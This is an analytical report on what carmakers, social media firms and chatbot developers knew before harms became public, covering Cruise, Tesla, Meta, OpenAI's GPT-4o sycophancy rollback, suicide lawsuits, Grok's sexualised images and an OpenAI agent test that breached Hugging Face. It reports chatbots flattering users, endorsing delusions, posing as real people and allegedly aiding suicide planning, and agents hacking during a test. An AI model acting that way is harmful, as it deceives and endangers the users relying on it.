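On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), the car's software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and the car tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. Cruise sent a team to the scene that night, which took more than 100 photos and videos, including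 one of a trail of blood.

The next day Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept some officials from seeing it. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the road safety regulator, NHTSA, also left it out. Cruise told journalists that the car had stopped after the impact, which was true but incomplete.

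California's vehicle regulator learned about the dragging from another government agency and made the incident public on October 24, when it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise soon took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. After interviewing 88 people and reviewing over 200,000 documents, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the causes the firm identified instead, including poor leadership, uncoordinated processes and an "us versus them" attitude. According to IoT World Today, Cruise's leaders were so "fixated" on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident that they gave the public selective information.

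This explanation is believable, because people who feel unfairly blamed tend to talk about the part that wasn't their fault. But Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, so the company did not try to hide the dragging forever.

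Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise made the more serious admission that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine under an agreement that let it avoid prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The two penalties totaled $2 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to compete.

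### Tesla's crash data

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. After a fatal crash in 2016, American investigators publicly urged Tesla and other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. So people outside Tesla also knew that drivers might rely on Autopilot too much. The later dispute was over what Tesla did about this risk and over its records of one crash.

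In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the distracted driver was entirely at fault. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

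Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a record of it to Tesla's servers. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find this data. An expert working for the plaintiffs then examined the hardware, as one had in the GM ignition switch case, and recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla found its own copy after that. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, and the verdict did not settle which side was right.

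In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla, which had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, had to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it.

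Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing bad enough to deserve punishment, since the jury blamed the driver most. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

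### Years instead of decades

The tobacco, asbestos and PFAS makers' papers took about 40 years to surface. These took much less time.

| Evidence | When the company had it | When the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: some features are "addictive-like" | 2018 | By February 2026 | Up to 8 years |
| Meta: Instagram and body image | 2019 | September 2021 | 2 years |
| Meta: effects of leaving Facebook | 2020 | November 2025 | 5 years |
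| Tesla: data from the Key Largo crash | April 2019 | By July 2025 | Up to 6 years |
| Cruise: the dragging | October 2, 2023 | October 24, 2023 | 22 days |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Facebook started in 2004 and could not yet have kept anything secret for 40 years. If Meta has a damaging study from 2018 that comes out in 2058, it will be missing from any table made today. So the typical lag for AI products could still be long, although some evidence clearly comes out much sooner than it used to.

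Social media feeds and self-driving cars have a documentary record partly because digital products log how people use them. Cancer from smoking took decades to appear in cigarette companies' customers, whereas Meta can count how many teenagers were on Instagram at 2 a.m. the night before. It can also turn a feature off for a random group of users and see within days whether they spend less time on the app. Companies therefore get evidence earlier, and they circulate it in presentations and chats that employees can copy and courts can demand. Self-driving car crashes are even easier to reconstruct because the cars film them.

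Usage data shows what people do more reliably than how a product affects them. If a teenager is on Instagram at 2 a.m., the app may be keeping her awake, or she may have opened it because she couldn't sleep. Arguments over whether social media caused a harm can take years, whereas nobody disputed that Cruise's car had dragged a woman, and the federal penalties followed within 14 months.

### What counts as a cause

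Suppose half of teenagers use social media heavily, and 30% of the heavy users are depressed compared with 20% of the rest. Overall, 25% are depressed. If heavy use causes the whole difference, ending it would bring the rate down to 20%, so it accounts for a fifth of all depression. But if half of the difference exists because depressed teenagers spend more time online, heavy use accounts for only a tenth. A single survey of both groups would give the same results in either case.

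Zachary Ward, an expert for New Mexico, used a state survey and the medical literature to estimate that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, but no survey records all of them. Meta's experts replied that studies had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. The judge thought this standard too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence, including experiments and the testimony of a psychiatrist who treats children in the state.

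Even if Ward's figure is right, it covers all social media. A 2024 survey found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day, 57% used TikTok, 50% used Instagram and 20% used Facebook. Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Taken literally, that would excuse every company whose customers also use a rival's product. The judge in New Mexico held Meta responsible for its own contribution, but an appeals court may disagree.

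New Mexico's consumer protection claims avoided much of this argument, because the state had to show that Meta had misled people or treated them unfairly, not that Instagram had made any particular child ill. In the privacy case, Meta's lawyer objected that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the false statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, but the judge still imposed the $25 billion penalty.

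## Chatbots and AI agents: what developers knew before the harm was public

New Mexico won its child safety case against Meta without having to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. Lawsuits against chatbot makers, by contrast, usually begin with one injured person, often a teenager, whose conversations with the chatbot have usually been saved. It is much harder to find out what the company knew at the time, because few of its internal documents have become public.

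The table gives the main dates in seven cases. "Admitted" means the company has said it or accepted it, "reported" means journalists or researchers have published it, and "alleged" means people suing the company claim it. The dates of lawsuits and published papers have no label because they are public record. None of the entries is a court finding.

| Case | Knowledge | Release | Harm | Disclosure | Response |
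|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 2025: some testers say it feels slightly off (admitted) | April 24–25, 2025 (admitted) | It flatters users and feeds their doubts and anger (admitted) | May 2, 2025: OpenAI explains what went wrong (admitted) | April 28, 2025: rollback begins (admitted) |
| Adam Raine and ChatGPT | By April 2025: monitoring flags over 200 mentions of suicide (alleged) | May 2024: GPT-4o (admitted) | April 2025: he dies (admitted), partly because of ChatGPT (alleged) | August 2025: his parents sue | September 2025: parental controls (admitted) |
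| Tumbler Ridge shooting | June 2025: OpenAI flags and closes the attacker's account (admitted) | Already on sale | February 2026: eight people die (reported) | February 2026: the press learns of the closed account (reported) | 2026: OpenAI's chief executive apologises (admitted) |
| Character.AI | January 2022: its founders co-write a paper on people treating chatbots as persons | September 2022 (admitted) | February 2024: a boy of 14 dies (reported), because of a chatbot (alleged) | October 2024: his mother sues | November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s (admitted) |
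| Meta's chatbot rules | January 2024: child safety staff object to some romantic chatbots (alleged) | From September 2023 (admitted) | March 2025: a man dies on his way to meet a chatbot (reported) | August 2025: Reuters publishes the rules | August 2025: Meta deletes the worst passages (admitted) |
| Grok's images | Before January 2026: safety staff warn managers (reported) | Late December 2025 (reported) | About 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (reported) | At once, because the images were public | January 2026: new limits, in two steps (admitted) |
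| Hugging Face breach | June 27, 2026: an alert reaches OpenAI's staff (admitted) | None, as it was an internal test (admitted) | July 2026 (admitted) | By July 21, 2026 (admitted) | August 26, 2026: technical report (admitted) |

### How flattery got into GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for much of 2024 and 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the model by giving it prompts, scoring its replies, and adjusting it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

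Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the user ratings count for a fifth of the total score, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.56. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.60, and training will push the model towards flattery.

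OpenAI has not published the actual weights, but it said the changes in the update had together weakened its main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also suspected that changes to ChatGPT's memory and newer training data had contributed, although each change had looked good on its own. Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

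### What the testers said

Automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, though OpenAI also tested its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of these checks measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

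For the fourth check, experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good scores and released the model. A week later it wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people in a trial of a new version of ChatGPT, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back to it every day. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

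OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees say that colleagues had identified the fault before launch. Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed flattery on Slack but nobody raised it in the formal review. Still, OpenAI's account would lead a reader to think the testers had only a vague unease. If the employees are right, OpenAI's otherwise frank account made the known risk look smaller than it was.

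OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that OpenAI's own published rules told its models "don't be sycophantic". The company therefore had a standard but no launch test for it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, work on tests for sycophancy was already under way. That counts against the idea that OpenAI was avoiding finding out whether its models were sycophantic.

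### The rollback

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained. When one of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT responded with a message of pride and support.

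By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and also flattered people. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG was better at maths, science and coding. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH, but it did not mention the fault that Altman had already acknowledged. This played down the problem only mildly, but it mattered more than the wording about the testers because GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

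The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists looking for such cases would find some in any group as large as ChatGPT's users, so the number does not show how many crises ChatGPT caused.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Three months later the Georgetown brief, by four former US government technologists, noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. It also asked who had approved the launch and which internal reports had mentioned sycophancy, neither of which OpenAI included in its account.

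### Earlier warnings and later targets

OpenAI's staff worried about emotional dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends, and some users said they needed them to cope with depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

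This was evidence about an older model, and OpenAI could reasonably have hoped that later training had fixed the problem. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology jointly surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 volunteers for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers did not control how much each person used the chatbot, so the heaviest users may have been the loneliest to begin with. OpenAI published the results in March 2025, so it cannot have been trying to keep the link secret.

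That same month, Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse, not for signs of distress, so most of the relevant evidence in the logs went unread.

By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI looks at this figure because it shows whether ChatGPT is useful. That explanation is reasonable, but the figure would also rise if users were becoming dependent on ChatGPT.

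In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside psychiatrists found better at recognising mental health problems. In October OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any population this large will be psychotic or manic, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the 560,000 ChatGPT had made worse. Still, a company set on hiding the problem would not have published the estimate.

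But users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In the same month, four employees told the Times, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over the worst competitive pressure the company had ever seen. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This target does not prove that anyone put growth ahead of safety, but it does mean that staff who wanted a less agreeable chatbot were arguing against an explicit growth goal.

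OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back for paying customers within days, and retired it on February 13, 2026, saying that few people still used it. Fortune (2026) put the remaining 0.1% of users at about 100,000 people a day, while The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* gave a possible figure of hundreds of thousands. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. If that report is accurate, the official reason was true but left out the more important one. Altman had, however, publicly acknowledged the problem in October, saying that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

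Some people were sorry to lose GPT-4o. A 42-year-old man in Arizona said it had talked him out of killing himself. But the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

### The families suing OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and offered to help write a note. According to the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in his messages. The HH update played no part in his death, which came two weeks before its release.

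OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company responded that the chatbot directed him to crisis services and people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

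The 200 flags and the 100 referrals could both be real, and both would be evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger while the conversations continued. On these allegations, OpenAI should have known about the boy, but possibly nobody there did, because a system can flag a message without any employee seeing the flag.

There is better evidence that OpenAI knew of the general fault. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, which said it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI did not say when it had learned this. If staff knew before April, OpenAI could have mentioned it in a warning to parents. The standing notice told users only that "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

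More families then sued OpenAI. Seven suits filed in November 2025 claimed that the company had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). California's courts have grouped such cases before one judge in San Francisco. The original request for grouping described eight cases, five of which involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026. OpenAI argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

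In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he spoke of suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months earlier, so at least his last conversations were with a newer model. By then the company had studied emotional reliance, published its estimates and spent months defending itself in the Raine case. If the family can prove its account, OpenAI will find it much harder to claim it did not know of the risk than it would in cases from 2025.

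State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight complaints mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds. The states cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known better. They also point to its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and to its claim that the app was suitable from the age of 12 or 13. A promise to work on a danger can play down the risk, much as a denial can, because customers who hear it will worry less. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that no system can be perfect.

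### An account that OpenAI had closed

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in and near Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to the authorities. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and closed it without telling the police. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not find until after the shooting. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

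OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided not to go to the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended going to the police, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. One complaint says who made the decision only "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs think it is true but cannot yet prove it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that department had been involved, and that public relations had played no part.

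Even if Kwon is right, OpenAI had evidence of a risk and kept it from people who might have acted on it. That meets the definition of concealment, but the company had a respectable reason to hesitate. Suppose 1,000 users a year discuss shooting people and two of them mean it. Reporting no one would leave those two free to act, but reporting everyone would also send the police to 998 people who were writing fiction, venting or joking, and the visits would hurt some of them. OpenAI's published policy was to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk". The case that OpenAI concealed the risk would be much stronger if its investigators thought the threat was credible and somebody overruled them to protect the company's image.

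The accused gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he was planning. That argument is easier to defend here than in the case of a user the company had already banned.

### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, in 2021. With many others, they also wrote Google's paper on an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, which appeared in January 2022. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" warned that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that somebody could use this to deceive or manipulate them. Eight months later, Character.AI opened to the public with a product that appealed to people because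 its characters had personalities.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with one of these characters. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes the suit by his mother, Megan Garcia, as an early test of whether the law treats harm from chatbots like harm from other products. Garcia alleged that the founders had left Google because the company considered their technology too risky to release. Shazeer had made a similar complaint in a 2023 interview, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

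That is evidence that the founders knew large companies were nervous, but not that they had evidence of children being hurt. The app also displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. But a lonely 14-year-old can know that a character is invented and still be in love with it, so such a reminder may do little to help.

Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued, and barred under-18s from open-ended chats 13 months later. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because of the settlement, no jury will examine what the company's staff knew in 2023, when Setzer began using the app. On the public evidence, Character.AI seems more likely to have launched the app before studying the risk to children than to have hidden what it had found.

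### Meta's written rules

Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were in *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

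A mistake by one employee would be easy to believe, but it is harder to see how so many departments could have approved this one without anybody noticing. They may have skimmed the document, as people do with long ones, but then their approval was worth very little.

Four months before Reuters published the rules, the Wall Street Journal had got Meta's chatbots to act out sexual scenes with accounts registered to minors. A Meta spokesman called this kind of use "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". He was partly right, because the testers had steered the conversations and Meta's rules did not permit explicit sex with minors. But he did not mention that the rules permitted romance with them. Parents who read his answer would have thought that only a determined journalist could get a Meta chatbot to flirt with a child. His answer minimised a known risk more clearly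 than any other public statement in these cases.

New Mexico later filed internal messages in its case against Meta. Reuters reported in January 2026 that in one of them, sent two years earlier, the company's head of child safety policy objected to romantic chatbots that posed as under-18s. The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected stricter limits that his staff wanted. Meta says the state picked the documents to give a false impression.

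Adults were harmed too. Reuters found that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive difficulties, died in March 2025 after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot. The chatbot had told him that it was a real woman and given him an address. Meta's rules did not forbid its chatbots from doing either of these things.

### Grok's images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had little chance to conceal what Grok was doing, because the results appeared in public on Musk's social network, X. In late December 2025 xAI made it easy to edit any picture on X by asking Grok, and many users asked it to undress women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

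The estimate for children is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500, and mistakes about people's ages add further uncertainty. The group is also a longtime opponent of X, which sued it in 2023 over earlier research and lost in the trial court. Still, the true figure would be appalling even if it were a tenth of the estimate.

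Musk wrote in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. This does not strictly contradict the estimate, because a picture of a child in a transparent bikini is sexualised without being naked. But someone who saw only his post would have thought that Grok had made no abusive pictures of children. He therefore minimised the risk by answering a narrower question than the one people were asking.

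xAI had been warned in public. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's "spicy" setting produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had also repeatedly told managers that the tools could create sexual images of children and celebrities. After the scandal broke, xAI first restricted image-making on X to paying customers, and about a week later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

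Some news outlets quoted an apology from Grok's account. The chatbot wrote it at a user's request, so it was not an admission by xAI.

### Twenty-four days at OpenAI

AI agents raise a different problem, because the harm can occur while the developer is still testing them. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, suffered a breach that began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's own technical report. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. On-call staff investigated and decided the test could continue. Another team had noticed related signs a month earlier.

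OpenAI had told the public by July 21, 24 days after the alert, and published the full report on August 26. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It minimised the danger internally when its staff let the test run, but there is no sign that it did so in public. Hugging Face had not yet been breached on June 27, so OpenAI had no breach to disclose then, and it acknowledged the breach within weeks of it happening.

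### What incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have run since 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* used it to count 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. People often cite such figures as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

The rise in recorded incidents might only reflect heavier use. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users of ChatGPT in spring 2025, and the Times put the figure at 800 million that autumn, an increase of 60% in about half a year. Journalists had also become more interested in chatbots. The number of incidents also doesn't measure the amount of harm, since one entry can cover a single man who fell in a car park and another can cover 3 million pictures.

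Each entry names the companies that built and used the system, the people it hurt and the articles about it, but it has no field for what the developer knew or when, which is a larger gap for judging developers. If two chatbots gave the same dangerous medical advice, their entries would look identical even if one developer had seen the fault in its own tests in March and launched in April, while the other had tested carefully and found nothing.

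Adding a field for the developer's first evidence of the problem would help a little, though it would stay blank for most incidents. The database relies heavily on news stories, and a journalist can usually find out within a day who was hurt in an accident, but the Times needed more than 40 interviews to find out who had read which test result.

### Concealment, haste or ignorance

OpenAI can fairly argue that it did not know how badly ChatGPT was affecting some people in early 2025. It had no launch test for flattery, and its investigators were not looking for users in distress. But it had reasons to look, since Krueger had raised the danger in 2020, researchers elsewhere had described sycophantic models by 2021, and the strange emails arrived in March. This looks more like negligence than strategic ignorance, because nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI turned down a test for fear of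 the result. The Hugging Face alert was also an honest misjudgement, as far as outsiders can tell.

Haste explains the April update better than ignorance does. Some testers had doubts that OpenAI could have looked into with a few more days, and no emergency required it to change ChatGPT's personality that week. Haste also fits Grok, where xAI added the obvious limits only after the abuse had begun. It does not explain why OpenAI went back to a version that its chief executive had called too sycophantic, or why Meta's departments approved rules they had ample time to review. In both cases, the company accepted a risk to some users because it wanted something else more.

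The evidence for concealment is strongest against Meta, since parents would surely have acted on the chatbot rules if they had seen them. The most serious accusation against OpenAI, that its public relations staff stopped a report to the police, is unproved, and the company flatly denies it. OpenAI also differed from the tobacco companies by publishing the study of heavy users, the account of its failed update and the figure of 560,000 people. The lawsuits could still change this assessment, because they can bring out messages that the company did not choose to publish. These could include messages from the Slack channel on sycophancy, which the public knows about only because three employees mentioned it to a newspaper.

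## Lawsuits, and why they can punish candour

A company's private messages usually become public because someone has sued it. People injured by a product in the United States mostly sue under product liability law, which can make the maker of a defective product compensate them even if they never bought anything from it.

### What an injured user has to prove

The student chatbot talked a lonely student out of phoning a friend in 14 of 200 simulated conversations. Suppose the company releases it unchanged, and a student who has dropped all his friends has a breakdown and spends a month in hospital.

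The student's lawyer first has to show that the chatbot was defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the student has shown that the design hurt him, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. In many other states, he would also have to describe a safer design that the company could have used.

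A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning, and the lawyer could argue that the company should have told students what its tester found. This claim depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The company need not have been able to predict which student would suffer.

The student must also prove causation. He may have been heading for a breakdown before he opened the app, so the jury has to decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor. For the warning claim, he has to show that a warning would have changed what he did, which is difficult if he usually clicks past warnings. Finally, he must prove damages, such as hospital bills, lost earnings and suffering.

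The company's knowledge matters much more to some of these claims than to others.

| Claim | Does it matter what the company knew? |
|---|---|
| Defective design, under strict liability | Not directly, though its records may help to prove the danger |
| Failure to warn | Yes, but it is enough that experts could have known |
| Negligence | Yes, along with what a careful company would have found out |
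| Punitive damages | Yes, it usually must have known of the danger and disregarded it |

California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the evidence must implicate an officer, a director or a manager with real power over company policy. So if the tester's result went no further than her own manager, the student might win only compensation. If the tester had emailed it to the chief executive, who released the chatbot anyway, the company could owe punitive damages too. This gives companies a financial reason to let bad news stop before it reaches senior executives.

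The usual argument for punitive damages is that a company that knows of a danger and sells the product anyway deserves punishment. Polinsky and Shavell offered a different one in 1998. If only one victim in three sues, a company that fully compensates those who sue pays for a third of the harm, and tripling the awards would make it pay for all of it. By this reasoning, a company that publishes its test results should owe less in punitive damages than one that hides them, because its victims can more easily discover that they have a claim. But American courts look mainly at how blameworthy the conduct was instead of using this formula, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional.

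### How discovery gets past a company's own choices

In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer questions under oath before the trial. A company may choose which studies to publish, but it can't lawfully withhold a relevant memo just because it is embarrassing. If it destroys one on purpose, the judge can tell jurors to assume the memo would have hurt the company's case. Lawyers paid a share of the award also have a reason to spend years reading the documents, which few journalists have the means to do.

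The asbestos letters, DuPont's files on C8 and Meta's study of people who gave up Facebook all came out through discovery. Discovery can also cover the logs of AI products. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that AI also makes it easier for lawyers to search so much material.

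Much of what lawyers find never reaches the public, because courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and most cases settle. Anyone can read the tobacco papers today largely because Minnesota insisted, in its 1998 settlement, that the companies open their files. Discovery also comes late, after somebody has been hurt and usually after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

### The case against writing things down

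VandeHei and Allen write that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," and they expect companies' lawyers to push for less candor.

1. A plaintiff who alleges negligence or a failure to warn must show that the danger was foreseeable, and one who wants punitive damages must usually show that the company knew of it.
2. A developer that tests for a danger, records the result and publishes it has supplied that evidence.
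3. Discovery will bring out the records it doesn't publish, so the only safe record is one that nobody made.
4. If two developers sell equally dangerous products, the one that looked harder for the danger will therefore pay more.
5. Lawyers can see this, so they will advise developers to test less, write less and say less.

Two suits from autumn 2026 support the second premise. On September 29, five weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own account of the test. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ran the test without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

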